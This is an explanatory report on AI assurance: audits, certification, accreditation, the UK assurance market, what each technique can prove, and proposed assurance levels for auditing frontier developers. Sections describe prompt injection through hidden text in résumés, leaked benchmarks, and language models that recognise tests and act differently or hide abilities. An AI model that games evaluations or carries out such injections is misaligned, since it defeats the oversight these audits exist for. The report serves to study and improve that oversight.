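# AI assurance: auditors, certificates and how far they can secure compliance

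## What AI assurance is and who takes part

AI assurance is the work of measuring and evaluating an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, and communicating the result to people who have to rely on it. Auditors, testing laboratories, certification bodies and teams inside AI companies do this work. The people who rely on the results include buyers, insurers, regulators and, indirectly, the public. The techniques range from questionnaires about possible harms to mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, does not define the term, as Casovan and Güçlütürk point out in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. However, the Act relies on standards, conformity assessments and audits, which are all part of AI assurance.

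### Where the idea came from

The idea of an AI assurance "ecosystem", with its own firms, standards and professional bodies, goes back to *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), published by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI). The CDEI was a UK government body that later became a unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It started from the problem that people deciding whether to use an AI system often lack the information or specialist knowledge to check its maker's claims. As a result, they may be harmed by a system they should not have trusted, or miss the benefits of one they should have. Publishing rules does not solve this problem, because somebody still has to check whether developers follow them.

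The CDEI borrowed from several trades that had met the same problem, including accounting, product safety and cyber security. An accountant gives an opinion on statements that a company's managers have made about a past period, while a product tester examines a product, usually before it goes on sale, and passes or fails it. AI assurance draws on both, so a company's announcement that it has had its AI "audited" could mean either. The CDEI also had a commercial motive. It pointed to Britain's cyber security industry, which in 2019 employed 43,000 people full-time and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy, and expected AI assurance to become a significant industry too.

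### The parts of an assurance engagement

For accountants, any assurance engagement (a single assurance job) must have five elements: a relationship between three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a conclusion. An invented case in the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) shows how these elements apply to an AI system. A growing company has trained its own system to sift job applicants and brings in an outside auditor to look for unfair bias.

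| Part | What it is | In the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | The organisation that answers for the thing under examination | The company with the sifting system |
| Assessor | The person or firm that gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion | The outside auditor |
| User | Whoever relies on the conclusion | Nobody outside the company appears |
| Subject matter | Something identifiable that different assessors could measure consistently | Which applicants the system passes |
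| Criteria | The benchmarks for judging the subject matter | A definition of unfair bias, and a limit on it |
| Evidence | Enough material, both relevant and reliable | Company data and the auditor's own measurements |
| Report | The conclusion, in a form the user can understand | The system favours applicants from a certain area, which may track ethnicity, age or disability |

The third row has no outside reader, so the auditor's work there is closer to consultancy than to assurance in the accountants' sense. In the government's example, the auditor goes on to help the developers fix the problem. This is useful to the company but gives a rejected applicant nothing to rely on, and an auditor who came back a year later would be checking its own work.

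Criteria are probably the hardest part to supply for AI. The UK government says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". It separates four questions for a bias audit alone: what "bias" and "fairness" mean in this setting, what the organisation does to manage them, how to measure them, and how much bias is acceptable in a deployed system. Only the last question yields a pass or a fail, and statistics cannot answer it. The CDEI had already warned that nobody can formally guarantee that an AI system's outputs are fair, because fairness is too ambiguous for mathematical proof.

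In first-party assurance, an organisation assesses itself. In second-party assurance, a customer or business partner assesses it, and in third-party assurance, the assessor is independent of both. A developer's own staff know the system, so they may well run better tests than any outsider could, but readers have more reason to doubt their favourable results.

### Evaluation, audit, certification, accreditation and conformity assessment

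People use these words loosely, and much turns on the differences.

An evaluation tests what a model or system does and produces a score or a list of flaws. Whether the score is good enough is a separate judgement. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests the most advanced models before their release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through these tests.

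In an audit, an auditor makes that judgement by systematically examining a system or organisation against stated criteria, and then reports a conclusion. The bias audit above is one example. The auditor may use evaluations as evidence, but may also work entirely from interviews and documents, without running the model.

Certification is a third party's written statement that a product, process, organisation or person meets a standard. A certifier might examine how a software company assigns responsibility for its AI, reviews risks and keeps records, and then certify that the company meets ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. A management system is the policies, roles, records and reviews an organisation uses to control an activity. The certificate applies to the company, not to any of its individual products.

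In accreditation, an authoritative body confirms that a certifier, laboratory or auditor is competent and impartial. Britain's only national accreditation body, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), has been developing accreditation for the bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001.

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a product, process or service meets specified requirements, including legal ones. It can include testing, inspection and certification. Software that counts as a medical device, for example, must meet legal requirements before it can be sold, and its maker demonstrates this through conformity assessment. In the worked example in the UK government's guidance, an independent body carries out the assessment. Casovan, Jones and Chaudhry (2024), in *AI Governance in Practice Report 2024*, written for the IAPP (the International Association of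 Privacy Professionals) and the consultancy FTI Consulting, also count reviews by an organisation's own staff, so the term does not always mean an outside check.

Business leaders know some of these terms much better than others. In a survey of 1,347 leaders for DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), 94% were familiar with compliance audits and 61% with conformity assessments. Only 35% were familiar with red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

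### Limited and reasonable assurance

Two audits of the same system can justify very different amounts of confidence. Accountants have established terms for these differences under ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work on matters other than past financial statements.

Suppose the hiring company states that its system passes men and women at nearly equal rates. For limited assurance, an auditor would mostly ask questions, read the company's own test results and check that the figures are consistent. The auditor would then give a negative conclusion, that nothing came to their attention to suggest the statement is wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must do enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, perhaps by drawing a fresh sample of applications and running them through the system. The auditor would then give a positive conclusion,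 that in their opinion the statement is correct in all material respects, meaning any errors are too small to change a reader's decision.

The difference in wording matters because a reader who takes "we found nothing wrong" to mean "this is right" overestimates how much the auditor checked. Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, since auditors work from samples and depend on what the client shows them.

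The AI field has not fully adopted these terms. Compact's *AI assurance strategies for black box models* concludes that the ISO standards for AI management systems cannot alone provide the level of assurance that the EU AI Act requires, partly because they lack alignment with frameworks such as ISAE 3000. A 2026 proposal, the AI Assurance Levels, would use its own four-step scale to grade audits of the companies that build the most capable models.

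### The chain of trust

Few people who rely on an assurance result have seen the evidence for it. They rely on an auditor instead. An accreditor may have confirmed the auditor's competence, and a regulator may in turn rely on that accreditor, but something goes unchecked at each step.

The auditor trusts the developer to hand over the version of the system that customers actually use, complete records and genuine test data. An auditor can check some of this but cannot easily notice that a document is missing if nobody mentioned it. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that assessors often struggle to get the information they may need, from training data and model parameters to records of how the developer changes the system after release. Some developers hold back because they worry about commercial secrets. Others keep poor records or do not realise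 how risky their systems are.

The accreditor examines whether the auditor is competent, impartial and consistent, but does not retest the AI system. It trusts that the auditor works on ordinary jobs as it did under inspection. A regulator that accepts the result trusts the accreditor's judgement and also assumes that the audit standard covers the law the regulator has to enforce. That second assumption is easy to overlook, because an auditor can be competent at checking the wrong requirements.

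The people furthest from the assurance process see only a name or a mark. DSIT's researchers held focus groups with 35 members of the public and found that participants looked for brand familiarity, word of mouth and kitemarks (quality marks on products) when deciding whether to trust a technology.

A mistake early in this chain can go undetected by all the later checks. If the developer supplies last month's version of the model, the auditor, the accreditor and the regulator can each do their job properly and the conclusion will still be wrong about the product on sale. A regulator can guard against this by inspecting the system itself, but that takes the staff and expertise that the chain was supposed to save.

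Parts of the chain are also missing in Britain. In 2025 the UK government found that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance. It judged the market too immature to benefit fully from accreditation, so its 2025 plan for auditor quality begins with building a profession. UKAS also cannot accredit firms that sell "assurance as a service", because of a conflict of interest.

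### The size of the British market

The most recent official estimate of the market was published by DSIT in November 2024, from an analysis by the consultancy Frontier Economics. It found 524 firms supplying AI assurance in the UK, with 12,572 employees and £1.01 billion in gross value added, a measure of what firms contribute to the economy. Only 84 of the firms specialise in assurance, up from 17 in a 2023 government study, and they account for £0.36 billion of this value added. The rest are 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 companies that use AI and have in-house assurance. The government's 2025 roadmap repeats the figure of 524 but elsewhere refers to 161 UK-based assurance firms, a sign of how much the size of the industry depends on which firms are counted.

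Forecasts vary even more. DSIT projected £6.53 billion by 2035 if the market kept growing at its recent pace. A year later the roadmap forecast £18.8 billion for 2035 if the barriers to widespread use of AI come down. (Cavanaugh and Camilleri date a figure of nearly £20 billion to 2030.) These forecasts reflect the hopes of a government that wants the industry to exist.

### The "silver bullet" question

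Almost everyone involved in AI assurance would find it convenient if a single process could establish that a system was lawful and safe, with no need for further checks.

A single recognised assessment would help companies that want to obey the law. Only 44% of the business leaders in DSIT's survey felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing UK regulations. Duties such as treating people fairly or keeping risks under control have no obvious end, so a conscientious manager can always wonder whether the company should have done more. The assessment would turn these duties into a finite piece of work with a price and a completion date. It would also help careful developers compete. When buyers cannot tell developers apart, careless developers can undercut careful ones, and a mark that only careful developers could earn would remove much of that advantage.

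Buyers would gain at least as much. According to Buckley's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (2026), most operators of critical national infrastructure, such as energy, water and transport, buy their AI instead of building it, and assurance evidence that suppliers could reuse would cut cost and duplication on both sides. Without it, every water company has to question every supplier itself, and the smaller companies may not know what to ask. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), by the British technology trade association techUK, describes demand beyond buyers, from investors who require assurance evidence before they commit money and insurers who weigh it when deciding on cover.

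Assurance appeals to a regulator mostly because it cannot examine every AI system in its sector itself. If accredited outsiders examined the systems and their results were accepted everywhere, the regulator's staff could concentrate on those that had failed or had never been submitted. Product testing and financial auditing are encouraging precedents. Hardly anyone who buys a kettle asks to see the electrical test, and banks lend against audited accounts without recounting the stock.

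The phrase "silver bullet" appears to have entered this discussion in February 2024, when the UK government wrote that "there will never be a silver bullet for AI assurance". It recommended combining several techniques across a system's life, and using more of them where the risk is higher. The *AI Governance in Practice Report 2024* came out four months later. In its chapter on third-party assurance, Casovan and colleagues quote the British definition of assurance but do not use the phrase "silver bullet".

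The government rules out only relying on a single technique, which leaves room for one process that combines many techniques and ends in one certificate. Casovan and Güçlütürk raise a deeper doubt by separating assurance from compliance. They treat compliance as meeting set rules, and assurance as a broader evaluation that builds confidence in a system's safety and reliability. On that view, a system could satisfy every rule and still give its users little reason for confidence.

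The bundled process is the version worth debating, and it depends on several demanding conditions. The criteria would have to include everything the law requires, and the evidence would have to cover the behaviour that matters. The assessor would need the skill to find problems and the freedom to report them. The system in use next year would have to be the one the assessor examined. Buckley evidently doubts that it would be, since the paper urges operators to replace one-off assessments with continuous monitoring. Finally, regulators and courts would have to treat the result as conclusive.

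## What each assurance technique can and cannot show

Different assurance techniques produce evidence for different kinds of claim, so a certificate that draws on several of them can still leave an important claim unsupported. DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* defines eight techniques. Two, certification and conformity assessment, mainly turn evidence into a verdict. The evidence has to come from the other six, and from red teaming and monitoring, which the definitions leave out.

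Suppose the company in the earlier example, which sifts job applicants, now uses a large language model, software that learns from vast amounts of text to produce more text. The model reads each résumé alongside the job advertisement and scores the applicant out of 100. Recruiters see the applicants in order of score and rarely read past the first 20.

### Impact assessment

An impact assessment can start before there is anything to test. The company writes down what the model will do, whom it will affect and what could go wrong, ideally after talking to recruiters and job seekers. Assessors judge how likely and serious each harm is, and make somebody responsible for preventing it. The UK government recommends qualitative assessments like this when much is uncertain, and measurement when a question has an objective answer.

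The resulting document might list discrimination against women, leaks of personal data and recruiters who trust the ranking too much. It is evidence that the company thought about these harms and planned for them, but it is weak evidence about harms that nobody imagined. Few people listing the risks of a hiring tool in 2022 would have thought that a language model might prefer résumés it had written itself. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools became common, had several language models write their own versions, and asked the models to choose between the human version and their own. Most of the models preferred their own, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely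 to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés.

### Compliance audit

In a compliance audit, the auditor takes a list of requirements from sources such as the law, a contract or the company's own policies, and looks for a document that covers each one. The auditor then samples the records to see whether staff followed the procedures, for example by checking whether a named recruiter approved each of 25 rejections. The report lists the requirements that the company meets and those it doesn't. It is evidence that the procedures exist and that staff followed them in the sampled cases.

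An auditor who never runs the model cannot learn how it scores applicants. Suppose a company must take steps against discrimination, and its files show that it instructs the model, with every résumé, to ignore race and sex. The files are evidence that the company took the required steps, but they don't show whether the instruction works. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions on commercial and freely available models. The instructions worked in simple tests. With realistic details added, such as a description of the company's culture or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates, differences of up to 12% in interview rates appeared, in favour of Black and female applicants. The models' written reasoning did not reveal this bias.

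### Bias audit

A bias audit needs either records of real decisions, with the race and sex of each applicant, or invented applicants who differ only in the trait under study. With real records, the auditor compares the groups' selection rates, often as an impact ratio (one group's rate divided by another's). With invented applicants, the auditor submits pairs of matched résumés and counts how often the model treats the two differently. Both methods estimate a gap between groups, with a margin of error.

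Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for the applicant's name. The models had to decide, yes or no, whether to offer each applicant a telephone interview. The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, chose applicants with distinctively White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. If the hiring company changed models after its audit, the old result might be wrong even about which group is favoured.

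The result also depends on which output the auditor examines. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and gave them to five mostly older models, each playing two kinds of recruiter. In all ten combinations, the models estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The jobs they recommended differed much less by sex. Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured women when choosing whom to call, so a company could probably find a bias towards either sex by picking the right output. (Part of the salary gap came from wording, since the male versions also used stereotypically male descriptions.)

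An audit by race and sex would miss the preference that Xu and colleagues found, because people of any race or sex can write their own résumé.

### Performance testing

For a performance test, the company might collect past applications, ask experienced recruiters to grade them, run them through the model without the grades and compare its ranking with the recruiters' grades. This gives a figure such as the share of the recruiters' shortlist that the model also ranked in its top 20. The figure supports a claim about how accurate that version of the model is on cases like those in the test.

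The value of the score depends largely on whether the recruiters were right. If they undervalued applicants who had taken time off to raise children, a model that did the same would get an excellent score.

### Red teaming

Red teamers attacking the ranking model might hide text in a résumé to fool it. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) describes one such exercise, with 16 attacks that combine four kinds of content (direct commands, invisible keywords, invented experience and altered job requirements) with four positions. The result is a list of the attacks that worked, with the steps for repeating them.

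A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but if every attack fails, the company knows only that these attackers did not succeed with these methods in the time they had.

### Formal verification

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a system meets a precise requirement for every possible input, which no amount of testing can do. Engineers describe both the requirement and the program in a formal language, then look for a proof or a counterexample. For example, they might prove that the software always deletes an applicant's name before the model receives the résumé. Such proofs are much easier for the ordinary code around a language model than for the model itself.

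The proof covers the requirement as written, which may not be what the company cares about. Karvonen and Marks also gave models anonymous résumés that mentioned a college network, either at a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or at Georgetown or Emory. The models could infer race from the college and became biased. The ranking could therefore discriminate even if a proof correctly showed that the software removes every name.

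### Monitoring in use

After launch, the company can record the model's scores, recruiters' decisions and complaints, and investigate anything unusual. Monitoring supports claims about what has happened so far with real applicants. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, studied 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment software company hireEZ. They built detectors for hidden text, one of which compares the text visible on the page with the text a computer extracts from the file. About 1% of the résumés contained hidden text meant to influence an automated screener. More than 90% of these passages contained no instructions and only added skills or experience, so a red team that tried only direct commands would have missed the most common method.

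Monitoring detects harm only after somebody has suffered it. It also misses some harm altogether. For example, a company that uses AI to screen job applicants never learns how well the people it rejected would have done the job.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the company runs 3,000 past applications through the model. Recruiters check every score and find no serious failure, which they define as a well-qualified applicant near the bottom of the list. How often might the model still fail?

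Let *p* be the true failure rate. The chance that one application goes well is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent applications all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

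After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test cannot rule out 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 failures a day at a million uses a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three million trials without a failure, and somebody would have to check each one.

The bound is much looser for small groups. If only 50 of the 3,000 applicants were blind, the bound for blind applicants is about 3/50, or 6%, and an overall figure of 0.1% would not show this.

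Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same mathematics to argue that critics of safety tests go too far. For common harms, a clean result is strong evidence, since 299 clean trials are enough to put the bound on the failure rate at 1%. Kaur also calculates how well a clean result distinguishes a model from one that fails half as often. With 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench safety benchmark, a clean result is nearly 14 times likelier from a model that fails 0.5% of the time than from one that fails 1% of the time. For rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, it is only 1.3 times likelier, which hardly helps to tell the models apart. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for frequent harms but fall short by several orders of magnitude for rare, catastrophic ones.

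Testers can learn more by choosing tests that distinguish safe models from unsafe ones than by simply adding trials. In Kaur's example, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failure of that campaign provides about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 clean benchmark prompts for a harm with a rate of 0.1%. These figures are illustrative, and a real red team would rarely know its own success rates. An attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models doesn't help testers tell them apart, however often it succeeds.

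Testers can also measure near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test question was to produce a harmful answer, even if none had appeared. The highest of these probabilities followed a regular trend as the researchers added questions, so they could extend it to much larger sets. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. These forecasts are rough, but a count of zero failures would have provided none.

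### When test cases do not resemble real use

The 3/*n* bound holds only if the trials are independent and come from the same population as real use. Suppose 5% of real applicants send scanned résumés, and the model ranks 40% of them wrongly because it misreads the scan. Its overall failure rate is then at least 2%. The company could test 3,000 typed résumés, find nothing wrong and report a bound of 0.1%, which is at least twenty times too low. Testing more typed résumés would make the error worse, because the bound would shrink while the true rate stayed the same.

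Karvonen and Marks's results are a real example of this problem. A tester who left out the company description and the top-10% rule would have found little bias, no matter how many résumés they tested.

Lack of independence is easier to overlook. If a tester produces 3,000 résumés from 30 templates by changing names and dates, the model may treat all the copies of a template alike. The test is then closer to 30 trials than 3,000, and the bound is nearer 10%. Gao and colleagues had a milder version of this problem, since their 24,024 pairs came from only 6,006 job advertisements. They accounted for it by treating all the pairs from one advertisement as a single unit when they calculated their margins of error.

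### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if it measures what its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Nobody can directly observe how good a job applicant is either. A company can easily measure whether its model agrees with past hiring decisions, but those decisions may be a poor guide to who would do the job well. Amazon trained an experimental recruiting tool, which it eventually abandoned, on ten years of résumés it had received. The tool learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's".

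Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested eight AI platforms for racial and gender bias and for whether they could tell relevant experience from irrelevant experience. Several that looked relatively unbiased failed the second test. A screener that cannot tell applicants apart will give men and women similar scores, and so may do well in a bias audit. Such an audit therefore means little without a performance test.

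Published benchmarks often have similar weaknesses. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, a particular problem for ideas such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. An auditor who relies on a published safety score inherits these problems. The bound of 3/*n* cannot correct them because it applies only to whatever the test counts as a failure.

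### Contamination

A test also loses its value if the model has already seen the answers. Developers train language models on huge collections of text from the internet, where many test questions are published. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several routes for this contamination: copies of the benchmark, blog posts that discuss the solutions, training exercises modelled on the questions, and deliberate inclusion to raise a score. Filters that look for exact copies miss paraphrases.

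*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an unusually direct check for leaked test questions, covering four publicly available models and 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it continue writing after its answer. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of these had appeared in the input. One of them, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, in one case including a spelling mistake from the original. Its average score across the 20 benchmarks was the highest of the four at 85.2, but fell to 68.6, the lowest, when the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong. This correction is harsh, because the model might have solved some of those questions without having seen them. Two of the other models lost less than two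 points, so heavy contamination is avoidable.

Hidden tests can leak too. In the same study, Kimi K3.1 Pro had to write four-part harmony, and the grading rules included a range for each voice. The instructions did not mention these ranges, but the model gave all four when the researchers asked it to list its instructions.

A hiring company faces the same risk if its auditor uses a public collection of résumés, which is partly why Webster wrote new ones. Fresh, private test cases are the best protection, but they make the audit harder for outsiders to repeat. They also stop being fresh once the developer has seen them.

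### Models that can recognise a test

Even a fresh and realistic test may mislead if the model can tell it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. Each model's score measured how reliably it rated a test record as more test-like than a record of real use, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

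That experiment measured models' ability to recognise a test when asked. During an ordinary test, models may not consider whether they are being tested, or may recognise the test and carry on as usual. They may also recognise a test without showing it in what they write. In all six models that *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) covers, researchers could distinguish test prompts from real ones by examining the model's internal activity.

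The evidence is mixed on whether awareness of being tested changes how a model behaves. Some models have behaved better, or concealed an ability, when they appeared to recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which altering a model's awareness of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour, by amounts that varied between models. It also cites one in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested had little effect on its answers.

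Suspicion that a model recognises an evaluation can be enough to stop an assessor from reaching a conclusion. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the aims its developers intended) because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

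Test recognition also undermines the 3/*n* bound. If a model behaves one way whenever an input looks like a test, all 3,000 trials reflect that one behaviour and are not independent evidence about real use. Kaur makes a similar point and concludes that combining more tests of the same kind will not solve the problem. In the hiring case, an auditor who sends hundreds of nearly identical résumés and asks for one-word answers gives the model plenty of clues that it is being tested. Replaying real applications through the company's normal software would give fewer. Li and colleagues suggest reporting how recognisable a test is alongside its results.

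### Faults that imperfect tests still find

Testing is still useful despite these problems. Most of them make it harder to infer from a clean result that a system is safe. They matter much less when a test finds a fault, because a single failure that other people can reproduce proves that the fault exists.

The hiring studies contain several examples. Gao and colleagues found a larger gap in GPT-3.5-turbo than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment had found among human recruiters at 108 large American companies. Their test used invented applicants and one-word answers, but it would still have given an employer good reason not to go ahead with that model. Webster describes an earlier audit of two commercial personality-prediction tools, whose scores changed when the same résumé was in a different file format. The auditors didn't need an agreed definition of personality to find this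 fault, because no sensible measure of personality should depend on file format. hireEZ has put both of Zhang and colleagues' detectors into its production systems.

Tests can also show whether a repair works. Karvonen and Marks found bias in realistic conditions, altered the models' internal representations of race and sex, and ran the same tests again. The gaps fell below 2.5% in every case, and usually below 1%. Xu and colleagues told models to ignore who had written a résumé, or added the votes of other models. These changes reduced the models' preference for résumés they had written over human ones by 17% to 63%. Such repairs can make the ranking model less biased, even if no test ever justifies calling it fair.

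The table sets out what each technique would contribute for the ranking model.

| Technique | What goes in | What comes out | Claim it can support | Characteristic blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | The planned use, and the views of recruiters and applicants | A list of possible harms, with someone responsible for each | The company considered these harms and planned for them | Harms that nobody imagined |
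| Compliance audit | Policies, records and interviews | A list of requirements met and gaps | The procedures exist, and staff followed them in the sampled cases | How the model actually scores people |
| Bias audit | Real decisions or matched résumés | A gap between groups | This version treats these groups this differently on this output | Other outputs, groups and versions, and screeners too poor to tell applicants apart |
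| Performance testing | Graded applications and a measure of success | A score or failure rate | This version does this well on cases like these | Rare failures, unusual applicants and wrong grades |
| Red teaming | Skilled attackers, time and access | Attacks that worked | These weaknesses exist | Attacks that nobody tried |
| Formal verification | A precise requirement and a description of the program | A proof or a counterexample | The requirement holds for every input | Anything the requirement leaves out, such as clues to race |
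| Monitoring in use | Scores, decisions and complaints after launch | Trends, alerts and incidents | This is what has happened so far | Harm before detection, and the fate of rejected applicants |

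## Auditing the companies that build the most capable models

The company that ranks job applicants can test its own product, but it almost certainly rents the language model inside it from a frontier developer, one of the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI. Any faults in that model carry over into the product. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit of the customer is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the underlying model. They also propose how outsiders could audit the developers. Several of them work for organisations that already assess advanced models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they are partly planning the future of their own young profession.

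Brundage and colleagues propose audits in which an outsider uses non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. To check this list, the researchers compared it with the latest 300 entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered all of them except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, and those that did little harm.

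### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade an audit mainly by how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1 the auditor believes most of what the company says. At AAL-4 the auditor assumes the company may be lying and has the money and skill to do it well. The costs and dates below are rough estimates that Brundage and colleagues made in January 2026.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | Cost | Ready |
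|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, a few internal documents, written statements by the company | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Some of the internals of key systems, samples of logs and training data, safety documents, staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
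| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Every model in full, all training data, any process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | All of that, plus tamper-evident records, the computing hardware and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities, such as writing working attack code, and does limited red teaming. The auditor also reads documents the company provides and interviews a few key people. These checks can expose abilities that standard tests bring out and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork, but they cannot expose deliberate concealment of any kind. The auditor concludes, in the negative form that accountants use for limited assurance, that it found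 no evidence of a certain danger in three weeks of testing. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other professions would not call this an audit.

An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, reads the records of release decisions, and asks staff how those decisions were made. If a developer ran a test for dangerous abilities five times and reported only the most reassuring run, an auditor who repeated the test or read the logs would have a good chance of noticing. The auditor also compares statistical patterns in the answers of the audited model and the public product, which guards against a company submitting one version and selling another. At AAL-2, the auditor still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving them, and would miss a secret model that appears in none of the sampled records.

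At AAL-3 the auditor can look into anything and watches major decisions as they happen. One of the main tools is compute accounting, which compares the work a company's chips could have done with the work its records explain. Suppose the chips could have done 100 units of work in three months, the recorded jobs add up to 70, and idle time explains another 10. The auditor would ask what the remaining 20 were for, because a large undisclosed training run has to use chips. Audits at this level should catch most concealment, but a company could still defeat an audit by compromising the monitoring equipment or colluding with others.

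AAL-4 borrows from arms control verification, and Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China. Chips would produce cryptographic evidence of what they had run. Inspectors would take sample hardware apart to look for tampering, several audit teams would work separately, and whistleblowers could earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power. Such an audit should expose even fairly small secret training runs and copies of a model with the safeguards removed, though an entirely new method of evasion might still succeed.

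Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 now as the minimum for frontier AI. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, perhaps those that in the past year have had a system within three months of the best available. Their summary says AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, although the main text says only that AAL-3 is at least very difficult. The dates in the table for those two levels also depended on significant investment beginning soon.

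The levels they considered practicable in 2026 therefore detect mistakes and carelessness much better than fraud. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a single audit to settle whether a developer has obeyed the law. A regulator who accepted an AAL-2 report as proof of compliance would be relying on the company's honesty, and a company that had deliberately broken the law would have the most reason to hide it.

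### Right about one part, wrong about the company

An auditor can also make mistakes when the company is honest. Brundage and colleagues use "abstraction error" to mean examining one part of a company and treating the result as if it described the whole. They describe four ways this happens.

An auditor may examine only a developer's most visible or best-behaved system, a problem Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness. A developer with one famous chatbot usually has many other models, including research models, previews for business partners and special versions for large customers. Suppose an auditor correctly finds that the chatbot refuses to help hackers, but the company's engineers use an internal version with the filters off and permission to change the company's code. The audit doesn't cover that internal version, which is riskier than the chatbot.

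Configuration drift can make an audit finding out of date even if the model never changes. A week after the audit, the developer might connect the model to a web browser, loosen a filter that annoyed customers, or send some requests to a cheaper model at busy times. Any of these changes could make misuse easier, so an audit report needs to state the conditions under which it stops being valid.

Parts that are safe on their own may also be unsafe in combination. A model might refuse to plan a cyberattack when a user asks for one in a single conversation, yet complete every step when a program sends it the steps as separate, harmless-looking jobs. An auditor who tests only the model could miss this risk. The auditor could also overstate the danger, because a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk inside a well-controlled system.

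Finally, a company may protect its product well but leave its model weights easy to steal. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anybody with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. A developer might require customers to log in, limit how many requests they send and watch for abuse, but keep the weights on a server that hundreds of employees can reach. A thief who copied the weights could use the model without any of those safeguards. At least two frontier companies have had research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues, who suspect that many other thefts never became public.

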